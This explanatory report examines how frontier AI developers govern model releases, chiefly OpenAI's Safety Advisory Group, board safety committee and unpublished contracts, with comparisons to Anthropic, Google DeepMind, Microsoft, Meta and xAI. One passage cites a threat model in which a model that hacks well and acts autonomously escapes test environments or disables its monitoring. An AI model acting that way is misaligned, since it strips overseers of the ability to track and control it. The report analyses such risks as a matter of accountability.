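# Layered safety governance at frontier AI developers: internal advisory groups, board committees and boards shared with partners

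## Who oversees safety inside a frontier AI developer?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Before releasing a new model, they test whether it could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer networks. Several groups within each developer's governance structure then share responsibility for judging whether the safeguards are good enough and whether the release should go ahead. These groups differ considerably in who sits on them, whom they answer to and what they can do when they think a release is a mistake.

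An *internal advisory group*, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), consists of employees who review the safety evidence and make recommendations to management. A *board safety committee* is a group of directors who oversee safety on behalf of the whole board, such as the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic also has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors. On a *partner board*, a developer reviews safety jointly with an investor, owner or cloud partner. Microsoft and OpenAI set up one called the Deployment Safety Board (DSB).

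### Boards, duties and public benefit

A board of directors holds the final legal authority in a company. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, the board manages the business or directs the people who do. In practice, directors leave daily operations to executives, whom they hire and can dismiss, according to the State of Delaware's guide *The Delaware Way*.

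A board committee consists of one or more directors to whom the board delegates part of its work. A Delaware board can give a committee only a few of its powers or nearly all of them, but not the power to change the bylaws or approve matters that need a stockholder vote. An outsider can therefore infer very little about a safety committee's powers from its title and has to look up the resolution or charter that created it.

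Directors owe the company and its stockholders *fiduciary duties*, the obligations of people who manage something on behalf of others. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company rather than for themselves. This includes making a good-faith effort to see that the company has policies for obeying the law and that senior managers follow them. The duty of care requires directors to be properly informed before they decide. Under the "business judgment rule", courts do not second-guess a careful, good-faith decision by directors with no conflict of interest, even if it turned out badly. Directors may also rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees. *The Delaware Way* adds that they should read such reports critically, but a director who approved a risky release based on a thorough-looking internal report would probably have a good legal defence if the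 report proved wrong.

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the greatest long-term value for stockholders and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end, according to case law summarised in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026). A *public benefit corporation* (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must instead balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit written into its charter. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is OpenAI Group, the company that builds and sells OpenAI's models.

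A Delaware court first ruled on the duties of directors at a public benefit corporation (PBC) in July 2026. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco describe the case in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. MPower Financing, a PBC short of cash, accepted money from two existing investors on terms that would raise their combined stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the directors had not searched the market properly. When directors of an ordinary company sell control, they must pursue the best value reasonably available for stockholders. The judge held that PBC directors have no duty to pursue that goal alone, and dismissed the suit. By statute, a PBC director satisfies their duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

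A PBC's directors can therefore hold back a profitable model for safety's sake, or release one over safety objections, without much fear of a stockholder suit. Members of the public have no claim either way, because under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions directors owe no duty to the people whom the public benefit concerns. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and in a private company they must together own at least 2 percent of the shares. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* gives $1.5 trillion as the expected valuation for Anthropic's stock market listing, which would make 2 percent worth about $30 billion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough, so a listing would allow many more stockholders to sue, though they would still face the same lenient test. The law textbook at Open Casebook calls the balancing duty "a bit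 toothless". That seems right about its power to force an unwilling board to act, but the duty matters more because it allows a willing board to put safety ahead of profit.

"The board" of a frontier developer can mean several different groups of people. A *nonprofit parent* is a nonprofit that controls a business, usually through the right to choose its directors. The OpenAI Foundation has that right over OpenAI Group, and the SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2026) announced his appointment to the nonprofit's board. A safety director on that board is one company removed from the people who train the models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on its legal obligations, describes another board, the directors of an Irish subsidiary, who oversee the most serious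 risks for the purposes of EU law.

### Five powers

People say that a body "oversees" safety when it may hold any of five powers. They often come apart.

The weakest power an oversight body can have is to be informed, which means receiving reports and, in a stronger version, being able to demand them. A body with only this power can know that a release is dangerous but have no formal way to affect it.

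The next power is to advise, which leaves the recipient free to reject the advice. Advice still has some force because an executive who overrules a written warning leaves a record of doing so, but that force depends on someone later reading the record.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company's policy on severe risks, gives the chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, the power to approve a release and accept whatever risk remains.

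The power to delay or forbid an action takes two forms. An *approval right* means the action cannot go ahead without a body's consent. A *power of reversal* lets a body undo a decision that someone else has already made. OpenAI's board has a power of reversal under the 2025 framework, which allows it to reverse a decision or order a different course. This is a strong formal power, but it has an effect only if the directors know of the decision, disagree with it and act. Withdrawing a model also does not undo any use that outsiders have already made of it.

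A final form of oversight is the power to appoint or remove the people who decide, and Anthropic's trust is the clearest example. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, an account of Anthropic's filing for a public share offering, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board's directors but cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Trustees who objected to a release could replace the directors who had allowed it, but could not use this power to stop the release immediately. At OpenAI, the chief executive receives the SAG's advice and also appoints its chair and members, either personally or through a designee. Members serve one-year terms.

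### A release, step by step

Suppose a developer has trained a model that may be far better at hacking than its predecessor. The first four steps below follow OpenAI's 2025 framework. The partner's review at the end is an addition, since the framework's decision procedure includes no partner.

The evaluation team runs automated tests whose scores serve as proxies for dangerous capabilities, and the results go into a Capabilities Report. If the model looks dangerous, a Safeguards Report then describes the planned protections, how well they work and what risk remains. The evaluators cannot forbid a release, but it should stall if they deliver nothing, because OpenAI requires the tests before any deployment that the framework covers. A report that overlooks something is a greater worry than no report, since everyone later in the process relies on it. OpenAI treats any one round of testing as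 a lower bound on what a model can do.

After reading the reports, the advisory group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a more limited release. It cannot block deployment. OpenAI states that its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has no ability to "filibuster", meaning that leadership can decide without the group's participation.

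**The executive's decision.** The chief executive or a designee decides whether to release the model. The release needs this person's approval, so it can't go ahead if they don't respond.

The board committee can review an executive's decision to release a model and require information from management, and the full board can overturn the decision. But the release doesn't require the committee's approval, so the executive's decision stands if the directors do nothing. A developer could instead require a committee vote before releasing any model above a certain level of danger. Delaware law allows a board to delegate that much authority.

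When a partner reviews a model before release, the effect of its silence depends on the contract. If the partner only has a right to see the test results, its silence has no effect. If the developer needs the partner's consent, the release can't go ahead without a reply. If the partner has a fixed period in which to object, such as two weeks, the release can go ahead once that period ends. A cloud partner might also decline to offer the model on its service, which could cost the developer a lot of money without preventing a release elsewhere.

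In OpenAI's version, the advisory group and the board committee oversee safety, and a model can be released if they raise no objection. One argument for this default is that if releases needed their approval, a committee that was slow or short of members could block a release without deciding to, and some releases are urgent, such as an update that fixes a security flaw. The drawback is that the executive's approval is enough if the overseers don't notice a problem or can't agree that there is one.

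This procedure is also changing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described three stages: research inside sealed-off test environments, use by the company's own employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next, so something like the sequence above now starts well before release. The company adds that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG. This is weaker than the 2025 text, under which the group assesses every covered deployment, although the difference could just be loose drafting.

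### Who answers to whom

The body that can stop a release is not necessarily the one accountable for it. The most useful definition of accountability here comes from public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens's 2007 paper on the institutions of the European Union, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

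Each part of the definition excludes something that often passes for accountability. The actor must explain itself to a specific forum, so publishing test results for the world at large does not qualify, although it gives a forum material to work with. The actor must be under a formal or informal obligation to explain itself, not simply free to offer whatever account it likes. Consequences must be possible, even if the forum never imposes them. Bovens counts bad publicity and vetoes as consequences, and allows someone other than the forum to impose them, as when parliament acts on a failure that an ombudsman has exposed. An advisory group with no sanctions of its own could therefore still be part of an accountability arrangement, provided that someone with power acts on its findings.

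Accountability in Bovens's sense also looks backwards. Requiring consent before a release is mainly control, while asking the chief executive six months later why the release went ahead is accountability. The two overlap, because people who expect awkward questions later tend to adjust their behaviour beforehand. Still, a body can be good at one and bad at the other. For example, a partner with an approval right might block a model without asking anyone to explain a past mistake.

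For each body, one has to ask who is the actor, who explains their conduct, and who is the forum, who judges it. Bovens points out that most links in a chain of delegation are both. Ministers, for example, judge their civil servants and answer to parliament. Inside a developer, evaluators explain their results to the advisory group, the chief executive explains decisions to the board, and the directors answer to whoever can remove them.

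In its dealings with leadership, the SAG looks more like the actor in this chain than the forum to which management answers. Under the 2025 framework, the group must give leadership its recommendations and the reasons for them, and leadership can overrule the group and decline to reappoint its members. The framework does not require the chief executive to explain to the group why a release went ahead against its advice.

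It is hard to find a body that can hold those at the top of the chain to account. Stockholders with a majority of the votes can ordinarily remove a company's directors, but a nonprofit has no stockholders. Christiano writes that "the rest of the world" should judge OpenAI and other developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. That standard is reasonable, but outsiders cannot require a director to appear and answer questions.

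If the developer's own executives sit on a board shared with a partner, they help judge conduct for which they are responsible, and if something goes wrong, each company can blame the other's members. Bovens calls the general difficulty the *problem of many hands*. When many people have handled a decision, outsiders struggle to establish who contributed what, and so whom to hold accountable. He also describes a *problem of many eyes*, in which one actor answers to several forums that apply different standards. A developer with an advisory group, a board committee and a shared board can have both problems.

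## What do internal safety advisory groups decide?

The findings of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group determine which safeguards a model is supposed to have before the chief executive decides whether to release it, but the group cannot block a release. Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the group's members are leaders from across the company, though the framework does not name them or set their number. When the members disagree, the chair makes the group's final decision.

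### What the SAG rules on

When it is unclear whether the framework applies to a model, the SAG makes "the final determination", a phrase that the framework uses nowhere else for the group. A model outside the framework needs neither a Capabilities Report nor a Safeguards Report. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release to outsiders, AI agents for internal use that substantially advance what such systems can do, and minor updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable.

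The group also approves the *threat models*, which are accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Each threat model has thresholds at two levels. An AI model reaches *High* if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping people with only basic training make a known biological weapon. It reaches *Critical* if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by enabling an expert to develop a novel agent as dangerous as the worst known pathogens. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development as well.

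To place a model on this scale, the SAG reads the Capabilities Report, which compares the model's test results with scores that OpenAI chose in advance. If the results fall below those scores, the group may conclude that the model is not High and recommend no further action. Results above those scores do not automatically make the model High, because the group also weighs how reliable the tests were. It can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by outside experts to get dangerous help from the model. The group's most dangerous error is probably to rate a model below High by mistake, because the model then needs no new safeguards and leadership can proceed without having to overrule a warning.

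For a model that does cross a threshold, the SAG judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It considers the model's capabilities, the threat models, the evidence that the safeguards work and the danger that other companies' models already pose. If a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. Before doing so, it must confirm that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. The framework does not specify who checks these conditions.

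The SAG must also try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is reasonable for a group inside a business, but it means safety reviewers have to weigh the disruption their advice would cause before leadership has considered it.

It is unclear whether leadership can overrule the SAG's findings of fact as well as its recommendations. The SAG "determines" that a model has crossed a threshold, but the chief executive or a designee makes "all final decisions". An executive who thought a model was not really High could presumably release it on that basis. But OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. At least some people inside the company would therefore see a disagreement.

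OpenAI also has a fast-track procedure for rare cases when a severe risk develops quickly, such as when researchers discover that a model is less safe than they had thought. The company can ask the SAG to process a report urgently, and the chair should coordinate an immediate response with leadership. The procedure sets no deadline and gives the chair no power to suspend the model in the meantime.

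### How the group's role changed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, adopted in December 2023, established the SAG. It already allowed leadership to make decisions without the SAG and the board to reverse them. The biggest changes since then are in how much information the board receives and how much depends on the SAG's judgement.

Under the beta, leadership appointed the SAG's members in consultation with the board, a step the 2025 version omits. OpenAI (2023) also planned to send the SAG, leadership and the board a monthly report on risks, and the SAG's chair was to share each case with the board when forwarding it to leadership. Directors would receive the documents "without needing to proactively ask". Under the 2025 version, the board's Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes" and can require reports, but directors must first suspect that there is something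 to ask about.

OpenAI also changed its test for releasing a model. In 2023, it planned to rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or below, and continue developing it only if that rating was high or below. The 2025 version replaced these ratings with the SAG's assessment of whether the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. OpenAI now considers it a mistake to measure safeguards by rerunning capability tests on the protected model, and prefers to test each safeguard separately.

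OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the new standard as a stronger requirement. It may well lead to better assessments, since a single rating can hide a weak safeguard. But an outsider could have checked a published rating against the old rule, whereas "sufficiently" leaves much more to the judgment of the people applying it. The revision that gave the SAG this discretion also removed the board from the choice of the SAG's members.

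Some outside checks also became weaker. In the beta, OpenAI promised independent audits of the evaluations, at intervals set by the SAG, and the SAG was to call for safety drills at least once a year. Under the 2025 version, outsiders evaluate a model if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and suitable testing is available. The SAG may also seek independent expert opinions on the evidence. OpenAI gave the drills lower priority and turned to continuously trying to break its own safeguards.

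The 2025 version of the framework was still in force in September 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, criticised the company for leaving it unchanged for 17 months, during which OpenAI reorganised into a nonprofit and a public benefit corporation. The framework requires a review at least once a year but not a revision, so its age does not prove a breach.

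A more serious gap is that the 2025 version specifies no safeguards for Critical models. It requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified them, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated its Astra model as Critical in cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. It described the safeguards in public posts but did not update the framework. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI was improvising measures it should have settled beforehand. The SAG therefore had to judge the most dangerous model so far without a standard in the framework.

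Under the looser wording of November 2026, determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG. The revised framework that OpenAI was preparing in August should show whether this wording reflects a smaller role for the group.

### A smaller role in the legal document

The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and EU requirements, gives the SAG a much smaller role. Before releasing a model, the company must write a justification for accepting its remaining risk, "informed by recommendations" from the SAG and external experts "as available and appropriate". If "as available and appropriate" applies to the SAG as well as to the experts, the company could write the justification without the SAG's recommendation. The SAG may propose changes to the framework, as may the general counsel, the head of safety systems and several other executives, and OpenAI's legal staff oversee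 the changes.

The Frontier Governance Framework does not make the SAG responsible for approving threat models, deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold or judging whether safeguards are sufficient. Not For Private Gain lists this among the ways the newer document is weaker. The omission is notable because it comes in a document that covers more kinds of harm. The Frontier Governance Framework applies to incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, far below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. It also covers the manipulation of public opinion, which OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025.

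OpenAI can reply that the two documents work together. The newer one refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for "additional detail" on how the company decides on deployments, and OpenAI (2026) described the older framework as "the foundation" of its approach when it announced the new one. The SAG's wider duties therefore remain in OpenAI's written policy. But according to Not For Private Gain, the penalties OpenAI could face under California's law are for failing to follow the newer Frontier Governance Framework. That document leaves open whether its reference to Appendix B makes the appendix legally binding too.

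### The Mission Advisory Council

OpenAI has another internal body, the Mission Advisory Council, about which very little is public. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety and alignment employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote a letter titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, the SAG and the Council, "because you hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI".

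The letter suggests that three people who had worked on safety at the company regarded the Council as one of its overseers. It does not explain who the members are, who appoints them or what they can decide. Neither the 2025 Preparedness Framework nor the Frontier Governance Framework mentions the Council, so it has no published place in the procedure for releasing a model. The Council might advise on OpenAI's mission more generally, with safety as only one part of that work. It might also review the same cases as the SAG, in which case employees would need to know which one to approach with a concern.

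### Who assembles the evidence?

The SAG depends on others to prepare the reports it reads. In the 2023 version, a dedicated Preparedness team ran the evaluations, forecast new risks and combined the results in a monthly report. The team could also request the fast-track procedure. The 2025 version does not mention a Preparedness team and uses "we" or "our team" where the 2023 version named one.

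In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) relayed the news and described the move as part of a wider restructuring. An Italian news report, Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, adds that the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed at the company but moved to work on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves.

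OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The spokesperson added that the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

Constantin (2026) updated *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* with the denial and noted that OpenAI did not dispute the division of work by subject. The two accounts differ only on whether people with separate subjects and a common manager still form a team. For the SAG, whether they are called a team matters less than whether anybody still brings their findings together. OpenAI's statement does not settle that question, though Constantin's original article concluded that "no single team now holds the whole picture".

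The SAG could lose its view of dangers that cross subjects. In an example from the 2025 framework, a model that is skilled at hacking and can also work for long periods without direction might break out of OpenAI's test environments or disable its monitoring. The company could then lose its ability to track every other risk, including biological ones. A cyber specialist might report on the hacking and a self-improvement specialist on the autonomy, without either working out what the combination means.

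The SAG could also lose early warning of risks that fall outside every specialist's subject. The beta gave the Preparedness team the job of looking for "unknown unknowns" and arguing for new risk categories when it found them. A specialist assigned to assess biological weapons has less reason to do this. SAG members can request more evidence, but only about problems they have already thought of.

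Dividing the work has some advantages, because specialists placed among cyber or biology researchers may learn of a new capability sooner than a central team would, and a central team can repeat one mistaken assumption in every report it writes. Jain could also assemble the findings herself or give someone else the task. But unless OpenAI has assigned that task, it falls to the members of the SAG, who would then be assembling the same evidence they are responsible for judging.

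### GPT-5.3-Codex and the reading of an unclear rule

The SAG's judgement can also affect what OpenAI's rules require. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. For large-scale use of a model at that level inside the company, the 2025 framework requires safeguards against *misalignment*, which protect against harm that the model might cause on its own initiative rather than at a user's request.

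The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the required safeguards. It argued that the release broke OpenAI's own safety framework and therefore California's frontier AI law, which requires developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Not For Private Gain later cited the allegation as a reason to question OpenAI's compliance, but did not examine the allegation in detail.

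OpenAI denied any breach. It read the requirement as applying only to a model that combined High cyber capability with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including the SAG, had confirmed this.

The framework's wording partly supports each side. Its table of risks and safeguards lists misalignment safeguards for High cyber models without mentioning autonomy, which favours the critics. The condition OpenAI relied on appears in the neighbouring column, where the company describes the possible harm as a High cyber model bypassing its controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI's reading fits the rule's purpose, since a model that cannot act for long without direction is less likely to cause this kind of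 harm. An early outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, listed the misalignment safeguards among the requirements for High cyber models, but with the qualifier "probably".

The two readings differ less in practice than the critics suggest. Under an appendix to the framework, OpenAI can meet the requirement by showing that a model cannot act autonomously. So even on the critics' reading, the company might have complied by presenting its evidence on autonomy as a formal case for the model's safety. On its own reading, it did not need to make that case. A formal case would have been more demanding, because it has to address every plausible route to severe harm and be open to challenge by the SAG. Indirect tests are also rather weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, given OpenAI's own view that testing shows only the minimum a model can do.

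Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes the final decision on whether a model is covered, but nobody is named to settle other ambiguities. In this case OpenAI interpreted its own rule, and the SAG, which would have judged the safeguards, helped establish that the model did not need them. The Frontier Governance Framework, published three months later, contains no equivalent of the disputed requirement.

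### Internal approvers at other developers

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which covered severe risks, the Responsible Scaling Officer made judgement calls on what the policy meant and approved decisions to train or deploy models. The officer also received reports of possible violations and had to notify the board of any that posed a material risk. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's co-founders, held the post.

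Anthropic's teams prepared reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, much as OpenAI's do. Other employees who knew the work then reviewed and commented on them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination together and informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Because the officer helped make the decision, the role had more power than any member of the SAG has. Having one person responsible for the answer also made it easier to know whom to question afterwards. But a co-founder who helps run the company is hardly independent of it, and a single official can miss something that a group would notice.

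Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that came close to a dangerous level of capability needed a response plan, which corporate governance bodies would review and approve. The framework gave three examples of these bodies: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, led the first, and Lila Ibrahim, its chief operating officer, helped lead the second. Approval is a stronger power than advice, but the framework did not specify which council would make which decisions. An outsider could not tell in advance which of them would have to approve a plan, or what would happen if they disagreed.

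Microsoft and Meta left the decision with executives. Microsoft's 2025 Frontier Governance Framework, which shares its title with OpenAI's document, gave the final decision on deployment to the executive officers in charge of the company's AI governance programme, or to their delegates. Under Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework, specialists assessed the risk, and a leadership team could then approve a release, ask for more tests or require further safeguards. Both arrangements resembled OpenAI's, but had no standing advisory group between the safety staff who supplied the evidence and the managers who decided.

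xAI's 2025 risk management framework provided for "risk owners", each responsible for reducing a particular danger such as cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. This makes it clear whom to ask about a given risk. Like OpenAI's division of preparedness work by subject, it leaves open who considers the risks together.

The table sets out these arrangements. Entries for companies other than OpenAI follow their 2025 documents, and developers revise such documents often. Where a document does not specify who can overrule a body, the company's board would still have its general authority over management.

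| Body | Members | Power | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders chosen by the chief executive or a designee | Decides whether the framework covers a model; assesses capabilities and safeguards; advises on release | The chief executive or a designee, whose decision the board can reverse |
| OpenAI: Mission Advisory Council | Not public | Not public | Not public |
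| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | One senior employee | Interprets the policy; decides on training and deployment together with the chief executive | The board, through its general authority |
| Google DeepMind: safety and compliance councils | Senior staff of Google DeepMind and Google | Review and approve response plans for models near a dangerous level of capability | Not specified |
| Microsoft: executive officers for AI governance | Executives or their delegates | Make the final decision on deployment | Not specified |
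| Meta: leadership team | Senior managers | Approves a release, or requires more tests or safeguards | Not specified |
| xAI: risk owners | One person for each area of risk | Responsible for reducing the risk | Not specified |

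## What can OpenAI's board safety committee stop?

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation can halt a model's release, even if the company's own risk rules would allow it. This formally gives the SSC far more power than the Safety Advisory Group, which can only advise. But the SSC's power over OpenAI Group, the company that builds the models, depends on a contract that OpenAI has not published, and outsiders know little about how the committee has used that power.

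### From recommendations to a power of delay

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024, six months after it dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman joined the committee with three other directors, Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman (OpenAI, 2024). The other five members were senior employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness. Six of the nine members worked for the company whose safety they were reviewing. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, became the tenth member in June.

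At first, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its initial task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's processes and safeguards, which led to changes in its role and membership. On 16 September 2024, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the SSC would become an "independent Board oversight committee" chaired by Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman remained. The new list of members did not include Altman, Taylor or any employee.

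Company leaders would now brief the SSC on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee could delay a release until OpenAI addressed its concerns. It had already reviewed the test results for o1, which OpenAI released that month, and the criteria the company used to judge the model fit for launch. OpenAI also promised that the committee would approve a new safety framework with "clearly defined success criteria for model launches". If the April 2025 Preparedness Framework was the result, it fell short of that description, because its main test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

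The announcement said the SSC would oversee launches "along with the full board", which could mean that either body may delay a release on its own or that the SSC needs the board's backing. The answer is probably in a written resolution that the directors adopted on 15 September 2024, the day before the announcement, but OpenAI has not published it.

### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

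The committee could have lost its role when OpenAI restructured. In December 2024 the company proposed a public benefit corporation that would run the business by itself, while the nonprofit worked on health care, education and science. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, investigated the plan. OpenAI then agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, and in October 2025 it made commitments to the attorneys general in return for them not objecting.

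These restructuring agreements partly settle who can hold a nonprofit's directors to account. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Disputes under the California agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

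Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance the public benefit against stockholders' financial interests. Under the agreements, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission when they deal with "safety and security issues", according to the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the signed text of the California agreement. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The same rule applies to everything SSC members do in that role.

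Under this rule, the directors cannot release a dangerous model because it would make money, but they can still consider arguments for release based on the mission. A director could sincerely believe that an early release benefits humanity, or that OpenAI must keep up with less careful competitors to have any influence over how AGI turns out.

There has also been some confusion over what the mission is. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's latest tax filing dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, although every earlier filing had included it. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published a year after the agreements, describes this as removing safety from the mission. That probably overstates the legal effect, because the California agreement defines the mission as the one in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and the Delaware attorney general's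 summary describes that mission as including the safe development and distribution of AGI. The omission is still strange, because the filing came out a month after OpenAI had promised to put safety first.

Another clause requires the Foundation and the company to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. A further clause confirms that the SSC can require measures to reduce a risk, and can even stop a model from coming out, in cases where the company's own risk thresholds "would otherwise permit release".

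Because of those last words, the SSC can demand safeguards even if the Safety Advisory Group has mistakenly rated a model below High. The committee can also decide that the thresholds are too lax, without waiting for the company to rewrite them. Robert Bartlett, a professor of law and business at Stanford, told LAist that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee.

The committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit who does not sit on the company's board. Kolter, the chair, has no vote there but may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He receives the information the company's directors regularly get, plus anything else they are given about safety and security. This should prevent the company's board from discussing a danger without him, but it does not help if management tells neither board about the danger.

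The attorneys general have limited control over later changes. The nonprofit must give California advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority, but the agreement does not require California's consent or set a notice period. It does specify 21 days for some other changes, such as a change in who controls the company. Removing the committee's power altogether would presumably break the agreement, which neither side can terminate alone. A smaller change, such as a new procedure for requesting a delay, would be harder to challenge.

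### What the unpublished contract leaves open

The most important unknown is whether a release can go ahead if the committee does nothing. The 2025 Preparedness Framework allows it to, whereas an approval right would normally make it wait. OpenAI promised the committee an "effective" approval right, "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. This could mean that every major release needs the committee's approval, or only that the company will not proceed over the committee's objection. Outsiders cannot tell which, because they do not know what the earlier practice was.

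It is also unclear which decisions need approval. Releasing a frontier model surely relates to safety and security. The agreement gives the SSC oversight of model "development" as well as deployment, so its authority could extend to a training run, a dangerous experiment or the use of a new model by OpenAI's own employees. But the agreement explicitly gives the committee power to halt only releases. That limit matters because the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, came from models that OpenAI was still testing. Not For Private Gain also asks whether the committee had any say over OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which may or may not count as a safety and security decision.

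It is also not public whether the full board can overrule the SSC, or whether the SSC's contractual rights would survive a stock market listing, which OpenAI's finance chief expects in 2027 or sooner. The company could answer most of these questions by publishing the relevant clauses.

The attorneys general are better informed than the public. OpenAI agreed to give California the contract and any material amendments promptly, so the state should be able to see whether the approval right is real. This safeguard depends on one office having the time and expertise to notice a problem. If the contract were public, employees and outside researchers could also compare what the committee was supposed to approve with what they saw happening.

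### Two requests for delay

The best public evidence of the SSC using its powers is Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought over its turn towards profit. Kolter said that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many others, he said, the committee had asked for information before its final review, and the wait for an answer had delayed the model. He also said that the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

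The delays caused by requests for data are the more revealing part of this testimony because they suggest that models were waiting for the SSC to finish its review, as one would expect if the committee had something close to a true approval right. If it could only intervene after the chief executive's decision, its questions would have had less effect, and it would have had to object to hold up a model.

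The testimony leaves out almost everything needed to judge how well the committee works. The quoted passages do not make clear which models Kolter meant, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. The committee may have made only two formal requests because OpenAI's staff fix problems before the directors see them, or because part-time directors find few of the problems that exist. The testimony describes the delays as "requested", although the committee can give orders. The lack of pushback may reflect respect for the SSC, but it also means that the committee had not had to impose a delay on an executive who refused one.

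Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review, written by lawyers from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the advocacy group Encode, nevertheless accepted the testimony as evidence that OpenAI was complying with the clause on halting releases. That seems fair, because the agreement requires the SSC to have this power but sets no minimum for its use.

The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict does not settle whether OpenAI has kept its promises to the attorneys general, which Musk could not enforce.

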